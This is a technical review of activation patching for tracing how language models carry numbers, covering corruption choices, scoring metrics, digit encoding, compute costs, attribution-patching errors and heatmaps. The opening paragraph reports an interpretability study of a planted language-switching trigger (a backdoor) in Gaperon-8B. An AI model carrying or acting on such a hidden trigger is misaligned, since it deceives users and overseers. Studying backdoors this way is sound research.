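Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Their main experiments replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise. In 6 of the 10 cases they read through, the noise had made the model write repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags where they expected English.

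They therefore repeated three measurements, replacing the phrase with common English words such as "the" and "of". When they restored the residual stream at the last token in layers 7, 15 or 31, or the MLP output in layer 31, the two corruptions gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. But restoring the residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect under noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read from the Latin phrase's own positions, and that noise leaves nothing usable there.

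Their single-head sweep covered only layers 3 to 6 and used only noise corruption. No head in those layers recovered more than about 3%. The two corruptions disagreed most in one of these layers, so the head scores are less reliable than the results for later layers. The same risk applies to number tracing, because heads that read a number token directly are often in early or middle layers.

Kulumba and colleagues had also warned that garbled output could widen the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but in their own results the gap was narrower under noise (about 6.4) than with ordinary words (about 7.9). The median logit difference was about +5.5 in the clean run, −0.9 under noise and −2.4 with ordinary words.

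Other recent work treats replacement as the default. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the choice of corruption can change which components a study identifies. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use replaced inputs for the tests in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One argument for replacement is that the model would actually produce every restored or inserted value. They add that the replaced input largely defines the task. If a researcher swaps 40 for 70, the experiment shows how the model settles on 40 rather than 70, which is a narrower question than how it produces a number at all.

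The model must also be able to do the task on both prompts. In *MIB*'s arithmetic task, with operands of up to two digits, Llama 3.1-8B answered 96% of additions and 88% of subtractions correctly. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so a trace of it on those prompts would have no correct answer to restore.

### What each measure hides

Harmful heads are hard to find when the measure is probability, because probability can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with names, replacement left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed, although logit difference clearly showed that it hurt the model's performance. Number replacement regularly causes the same problem, because a model given 70 in place of 40 assigns almost no probability to 40.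 With noise, the original answer kept a probability of 0.13, which left more room for a negative effect to show.

Probability also exaggerates some effects and shrinks others. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A head that adds the same amount to the logit in two prompts can therefore look decisive in one and irrelevant in the other.

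Logit difference avoids both problems. It also cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all numbers equally, which is usually what a researcher looking for a specific value wants. But the corrupted model strongly predicts 70, so anything that merely disrupts its computation will lower the logit of "70" and can raise the logit difference. In the invented apples example, a head that lowered the logit of "70" by 3 and left "40" unchanged would score 0.33 without carrying any information about 40. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

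The logit difference also needs two specific answers to compare. Replacing the number with another provides both, but adding noise provides only one, because no other number appears in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda therefore used the answer to the replacement prompt as the second answer for both kinds of corruption. Greater-than prompts have many correct answers, so for those they subtracted the summed logits of all the wrong years from the summed logits of all the right ones.

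KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence requires no choice of answers. It measures how far the model's whole probability distribution $P$ has moved from the clean one, summed over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

A head's effect is how much restoring it reduces this distance. The measure covers all tokens, so it detects shifts towards a third number that the logit difference misses. But it doesn't show whether the head restored the value or only the prediction that some number comes next, and the two are easy to confuse when noise is used for the corruption.

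KL divergence also depends heavily on the logarithm of the clean answer's probability. In the apples example, head A scored 0.50 by logit difference and 0.34 by probability. By KL divergence, normalised in the same way and with all tokens other than "40" and "70" treated as one, it would score about 0.80. This score is higher because restoring the head raised the probability of "40" twentyfold, which greatly increases its logarithm even though the model is still more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

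Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. When the results differ, they advise trusting logit difference most. Mueller and colleagues also use logit difference, but note that no choice is perfect.

Any measure must score the answer that a successful transplant would produce. In the maximum task of Hindupur and colleagues, that answer is the smaller number in the corrupted prompt, so they subtracted the larger number's logit from the smaller number's. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise kept 100 plus the retrieved difference as their target when they restored single heads at the last token of a number sequence.

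### Answers of several tokens

Suppose a model writes one digit per token and the prompt is "The sum of 25 and 7 is". Replacing 7 with 9 changes the answer from 32 to 34, but both answers begin with 3. A measure based on the next token can't distinguish them, so computing the head score would require dividing by zero. Replacing 25 with 45 changes the first digit, so the score is defined, but 37 would count as a success just as 32 does. The score can therefore miss heads that carry only the units digit, even when the full answer depends on them.

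Researchers have handled models that split numbers into digits by restricting the numbers they use. Hindupur and colleagues used pairs with different leading digits, which guarantees that the first token shows an effect. They also checked their swaps of individual directions in the model's activations against the complete number the model wrote, and found very similar success rates. Stolfo and colleagues allowed only single-digit results in their arithmetic tests on LLaMA 7B, another such model.

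A researcher who wants the second digit can add the shared first digit to the prompt ("The sum of 25 and 7 is 3") and compare the logits of "2" and "4". This changes the last token, so the sweep has to be repeated at the new position. For models with three-digit tokens, the problem arises only with longer numbers.

### Changing one operand or keeping the result

Many arithmetic studies change both operands at once, which makes a head that carries only one of them hard to detect. For example, the clean prompt might be 25 + 7 = 32 and the corrupted one 40 + 9 = 49. If a researcher restores a head that carries the first operand and the transplant works perfectly, the model computes 25 + 9 = 34, so a measure that compares 32 with 49 may show very little. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general case, in which a later component needs two inputs and restoring either one alone has no effect.

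Changing only one operand removes the difficulty. If the clean prompt is 25 + 7 and the corrupted prompt is 40 + 7, a head that restores the 25 brings back the answer 32. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) built their test pairs this way in *Modular Arithmetic*, with 200 pairs for each operand and operation. The drawback is that each operand needs a separate sweep.

A high score in this design may mean that the head carries the operand or that it carries the finished answer. Stolfo and colleagues separated these cases by choosing operands that give the same result, such as "the sum of 25 and 7" and "the sum of 14 and 18". Transplanting a component that holds only the result, 32, changes nothing because its output is the same in both runs, but transplanting one that holds an operand should still affect the model. They found that late MLPs lost most of the effect they had when the results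 differed, while attention layers kept theirs.

The usual head score does not work here, because the corruption doesn't change the correct answer and there is no damage to undo. Stolfo and colleagues used a measure based on relative changes in probability. With $r$ for the clean result and $r'$ for the corrupted one, it is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{rest}}(r) - P_{\text{corr}}(r)}{P_{\text{corr}}(r)} + \frac{P_{\text{corr}}(r') - P_{\text{rest}}(r')}{P_{\text{rest}}(r')}\right]$$

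When the two results are equal, this simplifies. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio $P_{\text{rest}}(r)/P_{\text{corr}}(r)$ gives

$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\rho + \frac{1}{\rho}\right) - 1$$

This is zero if the probability of 32 stays the same and positive if it changes in either direction. Doubling and halving the probability both give 0.25. In the same-result setting, the formula therefore measures how much a component changes the answer's probability, and a high value doesn't mean that the component restored anything. Successfully transplanting the 25 into "the sum of 14 and 18" should make the model less likely to output 32 and more likely to output 43. Checking for 43 would be a more specific test, since random damage also lowers the probability of 32.

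Zhang and Nanda found that, when the results differ, the formula also has the weakness of giving extremely sharp peaks under replacement. The corrupted model gives the clean result a tiny probability, and the first term divides by it. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 therefore counts as a relative increase of 99, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as a relative increase of 1. Stolfo and colleagues also tried a difference in log probabilities, which avoids the division, and reached the same conclusions.

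### Digits and the choice of replacement

A replacement can change a number's value a great deal but leave some of its digits unchanged. When 70 replaces 40, the units digit stays 0, so a head that carries only units digits will score zero. This matters because models appear to store numbers partly digit by digit.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the errors of Llama 3 8B, which has one token for each number up to 999. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer. A model that stored only an approximate value would more often be wrong by 1 or 2. They then asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It made errors on 6% of pairs that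 differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds, so close numbers were no harder to compare than numbers hundreds apart.

They next trained probes to read each digit from the model's internal vectors. A probe maps a digit $t$ in base $b$ to a point on a circle,

$$\left[\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)\right]$$

so that 9 and 0 are neighbours in base 10. On numbers that the probes had not seen in training, they recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and the other small bases stayed below 20%. A probe for the whole value at once succeeded in 1% of cases or fewer. The result for Llama is the more surprising, since its tokens give no sign that 375 consists of a 3, a 7 and a 5.

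To test whether the model uses this code, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped the part of the vector that encodes one digit to the opposite side of the circle. This should add 5 to that digit, or subtract 5 if it is 5 or more, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. The comparable edit based on a straight-line code for the value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digits clearly matter, but given the low rate of exact answers, the model may also use other codes in parallel, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

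Baeumel and colleagues found digit-by-digit processing at a later stage, in MLP neurons that compute the answer. For example, they ran Llama 3 8B on 123 + 456 = 579 and replaced the activity of its "hundreds" neurons with their activity on 123 + 562 = 685. The expected answer is 679, with the hundreds digit from 685 and the other digits from 579. Across 200 pairs, the average probability of such mixed answers rose from 0.23% to 45.79%. The probability of the second sum's full answer (685 here) rose by less than half a percentage point.

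They could see this because they scored all eight combinations of digits from the two answers. The logit difference between 579 and 685 would probably have risen too, but mainly because 579 became less likely. About 25 percentage points of the original answer's lost probability went to none of the eight combinations, so the swap also did some general damage.

Given these results, the digits of the replacement matter as much as its size in number tracing. Two numbers drawn at random from 100 to 999 have a 28% chance of sharing at least one digit in the same place, and a head that carries that digit will score zero on that prompt. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this by making the changed operand differ in every digit. To find heads that carry one particular digit, the researcher changes only that digit, for example by replacing 347 with 342.

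In arithmetic, changing one digit in the prompt can change several digits in the answer. Replacing the 7 in 25 + 7 with 2 changes the answer from 32 to 27, because there is no longer a ten to carry. For this reason, Baeumel and colleagues left sums with carries out of their main experiments. The same-result design can also mislead if the two prompts have the same units digits in the same order. For example, 25 + 7 and 15 + 17 both give 32, but a head that transmits the units digits 5 and 7 would look like a component that holds the result. Stolfo and colleagues used 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which avoids this problem because the units digits differ.

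The head that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen carries a number's overall size along a single direction, even though Qwen2.5 reads numbers one digit at a time. Changing only the units digit would barely affect such a head, but replacing 40 with 70 would affect it strongly. When a researcher doesn't know whether a head encodes digits or overall size, a pair such as 21 and 76 is a sensible starting point. The values are far apart, and each digit moves by 5, the greatest possible distance on Levy and Geva's circle.

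## What the procedure costs for each corrupted token

A sweep takes many runs because each restored run tests a single head. For one prompt and one corrupted token, the researcher makes one clean run, one corrupted run, and then one restored run for each head. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads therefore needs $LH + 2$ runs.

Other choices multiply this number. The researcher may test $P$ restored positions separately, average over $D$ noise draws, corrupt $K$ tokens in turn and repeat everything on $N$ prompts. The total is then

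$$\text{runs} = N\,\bigl[\,1 + K D\,(1 + P L H)\,\bigr]$$

Each prompt needs only one clean run, because its stored outputs are reused for every corruption. Number replacement needs a single corrupted prompt, so $D$ is 1, while Meng and colleagues use ten noise draws, so $D$ is 10. $K$ depends on the tokenizer as well as the prompt. "The sum of 25 and 7 is" has two number tokens in Llama 3.1 but three in Qwen2.5, which splits 25 into digits.

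### Counts for real models

With number replacement and one restored position, the restored runs for each corrupted token come to:

| Model | Layers × heads | One prompt | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 144 | 14,400 |
| GPT-J | 28 × 16 | 448 | 44,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 × 28 | 784 | 78,400 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 × 32 | 1,152 | 115,200 |

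The counts are the same if the researcher restores each head at all positions together, as Zhang and Nanda did. Restoring each head separately at every position of a 59-token prompt takes 59 × 1,024 = 60,416 restored runs per prompt in Llama 3.1-8B, or about 604,000 with ten noise draws.

The procedure is faster than one might expect from these numbers. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed 1,600 single-head replacements in Qwen3 on an Nvidia H100 GPU. In batches of 16, they took 13.98 seconds, or about 0.009 seconds per replacement. At that rate, testing all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B takes about 10 seconds per prompt, or about 17 minutes for 100 prompts. The position-by-position sweep of Llama would take about 9 minutes per prompt, or 15 hours for 100 prompts. Computing time becomes an obstacle with long prompts, larger models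 or smaller components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each neuron counts separately at each position.

### Savings that leave the scores unchanged

A restored run is identical to the corrupted run before the restored layer, so the researcher can store the corrupted run's residual stream at every layer and start the restored run at the layer of the head under test. In a model with 32 layers, the number of layers to run falls from 32 for a head in the first layer to one for a head in the last. The average is 16.5, about half of a full run.

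Restoring a head at one position also leaves all earlier positions as they were in the corrupted run, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The researcher can therefore reuse the stored keys and values of those positions and recompute only the restored position and whatever follows it. When the restored position is the last token, only that position is recomputed, and it attends to the rest of the prompt through the stored keys and values.

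Suppose that a prompt for Llama 3.1-8B has 59 tokens and the number is the 40th. A convenient unit of work is one layer processing one position, and a full run takes 32 × 59 = 1,888 of these units. Sweeping all 1,024 heads at the last token takes 1,024 × 16.5 = 16,896 units, or about nine full runs. The table gives the work for this and two other designs:

| Where each head is restored | Restored runs | Work, in full runs |
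|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 1,024 | 9 |
| All positions together | 1,024 | 179 |
| Each position from the number onwards, separately | 20,480 | 1,879 |

The last row omits the 39 positions before the number, where every score is 0.

These figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. A GPU that processes one position at a time is mostly idle, so the researcher also needs batching. Each batch holds many copies of the corrupted prompt, with a different head restored in each copy. The 32 heads of one layer can form one batch because they share a starting layer, and 32 such batches cover all of Llama. Batching lets the GPU do the same amount of arithmetic in parallel. Apart from rounding, none of these shortcuts changes any score.

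### Sweeping fewer heads and fewer tokens

A researcher can also skip heads that are unlikely to matter. To find them, the researcher can restore the whole residual stream vector at the last token after each layer in turn, which takes only 32 runs in Llama. The score is 0 before any head has moved the number to the last token and reaches 1 after the final layer, so the heads that move it should be in the layers where the score climbs. If the score climbs over five layers, 160 heads remain, and the whole job takes 192 restored runs instead of 1,024. Hindupur and colleagues, for example, compared heads only within layer 14.

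This saving can reduce accuracy, especially if the first stage restores whole attention layers instead of the residual stream. A helpful and a harmful head in the same layer, like heads 0 and 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, can cancel each other out, making the layer look unimportant. Heads that move the number between earlier tokens also need a separate trace at their own positions.

Kramár and colleagues tested a more general version in which they replaced fixed groups of components together, then examined the groups with large effects. If only one of Llama's 1,024 heads had any effect, repeatedly splitting the heads into three groups would find it in 21 runs, three in each of seven rounds, because $3^7$ is 2,187. In practice many heads have small effects, and each group's result combines them.

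Researchers can also corrupt several tokens together. In a model with one-digit tokens, corrupting both digits of 25 at once takes one sweep instead of two, but it doesn't show which digit a head carries. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a study of how models weigh conflicting sources, Pradhan and Goley (2026) grouped much longer stretches of text, adding noise to the tokens that present one source's methods and statistics.

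Grouping restored positions saves more runs. A prompt with two numbers divides into five regions: the first number, the words between the numbers, the second number, the words after it and the last token. Restoring each head in one region at a time takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 runs in Llama, compared with 60,416 for 59 separate positions. The researcher can then split only the regions that show an effect. Regions also let the researcher average over prompts of different lengths, where the twelfth token may be a number in one prompt and a verb in the next.

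### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the score of every head without any restored runs. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation, because exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every measurement. The method uses the gradient for each entry of a head's output $z$, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes when that entry increases slightly. A single backward pass, also used in training, computes the gradients for all heads at all positions.

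The researcher multiplies each entry's gradient by the amount the entry would change if the head were clean, then adds the products. Dividing by the usual gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences gives an estimated head score:

$$\hat{S}(\ell,h) = \frac{\left(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z D_{\text{corr}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corr}}}$$

Here $\nabla_z D_{\text{corr}}$ is the gradient in the corrupted run. In the apples example, the gap was 9 and restoring head A raised the logit difference by 4.5, for a score of 0.50. If head A's output had only two entries, with gradients of 1.5 and −0.5, and restoring the head changed them by 2 and −1, the predicted rise would be 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 3.5. The estimated score would then be 3.5 / 9 ≈ 0.39.

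The method takes two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, and one backward pass. For the 59-token prompt in Llama, these three passes yield all 60,416 estimates. The estimates can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and restoring a head can be a large change. They would be exact if the logit difference changed linearly as a head was restored, but the softmaxes, MLPs and normalisation in later layers make the response nonlinear.

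### Why a saturated softmax hides heads

The softmax turns a head's attention scores into weights that sum to one. Consider the weight $\alpha$ on a single token while the scores of all other tokens stay fixed. If $s$ is the amount by which this token's score exceeds the combined score of the others, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{ds} = \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

The slope is close to zero whenever the weight is close to 0 or 1, and the softmax is then saturated.

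Suppose head A's output feeds the query of a later head C, and in the corrupted run $s = -7$, so head C's attention weight on the number is only 0.0009. The slope of the weight with respect to $s$ is also about 0.0009. Restoring head A raises $s$ by 9, to +2, so the true weight becomes 0.88. The gradient predicts a rise of only 9 × 0.0009 = 0.008, about a hundred times too small. If head A acts mainly through head C, attribution patching gives it a score near zero, and a researcher who trusts the estimates will not test it.

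As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 7 in this example. A gradient taken at the starting point does not show what happens beyond that threshold.

Heads that only copy a number's value should be less affected by this. When the attention weights stay the same, as they often do under number replacement, a head's output is a linear function of the values it reads, apart from normalisation. *Whose Effect Is It?* offers some support from experiments that swapped a model's whole state at one site. The swap kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

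### The corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues developed two corrections, and call the corrected method AtP\*. The first deals with saturation. If the researcher wants to replace a head's query or key, the method computes the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only from that point on:

$$\hat{I} = \left(\text{attn}_{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{attn}}$$

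Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the measurement. Applying this correction to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, but it recomputes only the softmax that the replaced query or key feeds directly. In an ordinary sweep over head outputs, the saturated softmax belongs to a later head, as with heads A and C, so the correction doesn't change the estimate.

The second correction, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. Say that a head raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through one later layer, for a total of +0.2. If the gradient puts the indirect part at −5.0, an error of 4%, the estimated total is 0 and the head vanishes from the list. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then combines the absolute values of the $L$ estimates:

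$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{I}_{\ell}\right|$$

In a 32-layer model, blocking the one layer responsible gives 5 and the other passes give 0, so the result is 5/31 = 0.16. This puts the head back on the list, but taking absolute values discards its sign, so GradDrop can't separate helpful heads from harmful ones. It also takes 32 backward passes, or about half that if the implementation reuses intermediate results. Of the three neurons that GradDrop recovered most dramatically in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect.

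Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using prompts about cities, names, the choice between "a" and "an", and random text. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less total compute than random search, grouping or sampling, and AtP\* improved on it. For attention on one prompt about cities, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

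The study is limited as evidence about head scores for numbers because its main experiments inserted corrupted outputs into the clean run, whereas computing a head score means restoring clean outputs in the corrupted run. When Kramár and colleagues tried restoration on the task with names, AtP\* did notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. They also judged the methods by their ranking of components, so the results don't show how far an estimated score is from the true one.

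### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors directly, by comparing the estimates with exact patching. They took the five heads with the largest true effects and divided the average error on those heads by the range of true scores. They also tested a correction that adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

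where $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This term captures how the response curves. It can overshoot when the change is large, so a second version splits the change into five steps. The errors on greater-than prompts were:

| Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
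| Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |

In GPT-2 small, the five heads that attribution patching ranked highest overlapped with the true top five by 70%, and the top ten overlapped by only about half. The prompts ask for a later year, but Zhang and Wang corrupted them by putting a random token in a fixed position near the start instead of changing the year, so the test doesn't quite trace a number.

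Errors of this size can remove an important head from the list. In the task with names, head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The one-step correction moved it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of later layers, not to the curve at the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This explains why fixes close to the component achieve only part of the possible gain. On the heads of Pythia-410M, their own implementation of AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the one-step correction reduced it to 1.0%. (These percentages cover heads of all sizes, so they are far lower than those for the top five.)

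The correction may take too much compute to be worthwhile in a head sweep. On models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the one-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. An exact sweep of Llama's 1,024 heads on 200 prompts would take about half an hour at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, though they used a faster GPU.

Attribution patching can also closely match exact patching. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1-70B, replacing each corrupted output with a clean mean as Todd and colleagues did. The two sets of effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, and the top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, probably because most heads have effects near zero and their order is largely noise. This comparison tested restoration, the direction in which AtP\* did badly on a different task.

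At the other extreme, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.089 in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The comparison covered whole layers, which change more than single heads do, and Kramár and colleagues had expected gradients to be less reliable for such large components.

Given this spread, the estimates are best used to choose which heads to test exactly. An overestimate does little harm, since a restored run exposes it, but an underestimate is harder to catch. Kramár and colleagues suggest replacing random sets of the remaining components and comparing the results with and without a given component in the set. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of anything the ranking missed.

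Zhang and colleagues tested whether learning the errors improves the estimates. They ran exact sweeps of all 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and all 1,152 in Qwen3-8B, and found that a head's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. On factual prompts, corrections learned from 50 other prompts cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. On the task with names, the same procedure raised the error in Qwen2.5 by 52%. Learning the corrections also takes compute upfront. For an analysis of 100 prompts, a typical size for a head sweep, using the same compute to run exact tests on the heads with the largest estimates gave lower errors than the learned corrections in every setting.

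## How to read the head-by-layer heatmap

A sweep gives one score for every head, and researchers usually plot the scores as a grid of coloured cells. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its heatmap has 1,024 cells. Each heatmap shows the scores for one corrupted token and one restored position, so a prompt with two numbers needs at least two heatmaps, and more if the researcher restores heads at several positions.

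### The grid and its colours

One axis gives the layer and the other gives the head's index within that layer. The order of the layers matters because a head in layer 14 can use the output of layer 10, but not the reverse. The head index is arbitrary, since swapping two heads in a layer along with their weights would leave the model unchanged. Adjacent bright cells in a layer are therefore no more closely related than distant ones, and heads with the same index in different layers have no special connection.

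Grouped-query attention is a partial exception, because the heads that share keys and values are neighbours. In Llama 3.1-8B, heads 0 to 3 of a layer form one such block and heads 4 to 7 form the next. In Wessel's study of abstract patterns, heads 1 and 2 of layer 15, which belong to the same block, were among the five strongest Llama heads in their group.

The clearest colour scale is white at 0, with one colour for positive scores, another for negative ones and equal limits on both sides. All panels should share these limits. If the plotting software fits the colours to each panel separately, a head that scores 0.04 in one panel can look as bright as a head that scores 0.50 in another. When the scores are not normalised, however, a shared scale can hide the pattern in a panel with low scores. In one of Wessel's Gemma groups, the strongest head scored over six times as high with ten examples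 in the prompt as with one. A shared scale would leave the one-example panel almost blank, even though the leading heads were largely the same in both panels.

A negative cell means that restoring the head moved the answer further from the clean one. Under number replacement, such a head still responds to the number, since otherwise its output would be the same in both runs. One possible cause is a head that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) mentions one in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had described. In the apples example, a head of this kind lowers the logit of "40" in the clean run and the logit of "70" in the corrupted run. Restoring its clean output lowers "40" and stops lowering "70", and both changes reduce the logit difference.

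### Why the scores need not add up to 1

Each score is the share of the damage that restoring one head repairs. These shares can overlap, so the heatmap doesn't show how the work is divided among heads. Suppose that head E copies 40 from the number token to "apples", and head A copies it from there to the last token. If this route accounts for half of the damage, restoring E at "apples" gives 0.5, and restoring A at the last token also gives 0.5. The scores add up to 1, although the two heads together account for only half of the damage, because A's clean output already contains the value that E copied.

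Restoring several components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLPs of 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers at once in GPT-2 XL. On factual prompts with noise corruption, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects, respectively. They suggest that joint restoration may keep corrupted information from flowing between the restored layers, or that several layers may perform a step that none performs alone.

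Wessel found that restoring groups of heads together can raise accuracy by more or less than the sum of their separate gains. She took head outputs from prompts with ten examples of a pattern and put them into prompts with fewer. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B answered 1% of questions on one pattern correctly. Restoring one group of heads raised this to 31%, restoring a later group raised it to 17.5%, and restoring both raised it to 56%. The joint gain was 55 points, while the separate gains added up to 46.5. With one example, accuracy started at 16.5%, and restoring the same two groups separately raised it by 54 and 50.5 points. Restoring all the groups together raised it by only 71 points, partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

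### Common patterns

The heatmap most clearly suggests that heads transport a number when a few cells are bright in the middle layers at the last token and nearly all the others are close to zero. A small set of heads has then probably brought the number to the last token, where later layers use it. Wessel found a close parallel with words when she kept the prompt's pattern fixed, changed the tokens that filled it, and looked for heads that bring the answer token to the end of the prompt. In Llama 3.1-8B, given ten examples, head 3 of layer 16 scored 7.47 and the next-highest head scored 2.98. Across her models, about 90% of heads had scores near zero.

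Bright cells in the last few layers are harder to interpret. A head there may write the answer almost directly into the logits, or it may move a result that the model has already computed at an earlier token. As with any restored head, the cell does not show where the calculation took place, because earlier layers may have done it. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) put corrupted head outputs into otherwise clean runs of a small model trained on one mathematical task, and plotted the resulting KL divergence for each head. The selected circuit consisted of all the heads in the last layer, and the paper concluded that exponentiation relies mainly on the latest layers. But anything the model computes at earlier positions must pass through some attention layer to reach the answer, so the last layer would also show strong effects if earlier layers did most of the arithmetic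 and the last layer moved the result to the answer position.

If the researcher restores heads at the number token itself, cells in the early layers may be bright even for heads that move no information between tokens. For example, a head in layer 2 can read the vector at "40" and write part of it back at the same position. Restoring that output puts some information about 40 back into a vector that otherwise represents 70, which affects every later head that reads that position.

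In a model with one-digit tokens, an early head may instead be combining the digits into one number. To check, the researcher can corrupt only the 4 in 47 and restore head outputs at the 7. A head that attends only to the 7 scores about zero in this test, unless an earlier head has already brought the 4 to that position.

Sometimes no cell is bright and many have scores of 0.01 to 0.03. Many heads may each carry a little of the number, or the researcher may have restored them at the wrong position. Restoring the whole residual stream vector at the same position helps separate these explanations. If the score for the vector after layer 20 is close to 1 while no head exceeds 0.03, the number did reach that position, and either many heads each carry part of it or several must act together. If the vector also scores close to zero in every layer before the last few, the model is probably using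 the number somewhere else first. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise keeping the difference between the two prompts narrow, because restoring single components tends to have low sensitivity.

### Comparing the panels for two operands

The clean prompt is "The sum of 25 and 7 is", whose answer is 32. For the first panel, the researcher replaces 25 with 76, so the corrupted answer is 83. For the second, the researcher replaces 7 with 2, so the corrupted answer is 27. Both panels have the same 1,024 cells, so a reader can compare the panels head by head at the last token.

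A head that carries only the first operand should be bright in the first panel and dark in the second. When only the 7 changes, the head reads the same 25 in both runs, so its clean and corrupted outputs are almost identical and restoring the clean output has almost no effect. A head that carries the finished sum should be bright in both panels, because its output changes whenever either operand does.

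| First panel (25 corrupted) | Second panel (7 corrupted) | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Dark | The head carries the first operand |
| Dark | Bright | The head carries the second operand |
| Bright | Bright | The head carries both operands, or a result computed from them |
| Dark | Dark | The head carries neither, or its effect depends on other heads |

The prompts with different operands and equal results, which Stolfo and colleagues used, can separate the two explanations in the third row.

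The order of the numbers makes the panels asymmetric. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "25" cannot contain anything about the 7, but the vector at "7" may contain information about the 25. A head at the last token that attends only to "25" can be bright only in the first panel, while one that attends only to "7" can be bright in both. From the attention weights alone, the head that attends to "7" would seem to carry only the second operand.

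A head may also follow a position rather than a particular number. Repeating both sweeps with "The sum of 7 and 25 is" tests this. If the head is now bright for the 7, it carries whichever number comes first.

Each panel is normalised by its own gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, so the same colour can represent very different changes in logits in different panels. A panel with a small gap is also noisier. If replacing the 7 moves the logit difference by only 0.5, a random fluctuation of 0.1 changes the score by 0.2.

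### Chance and averaging

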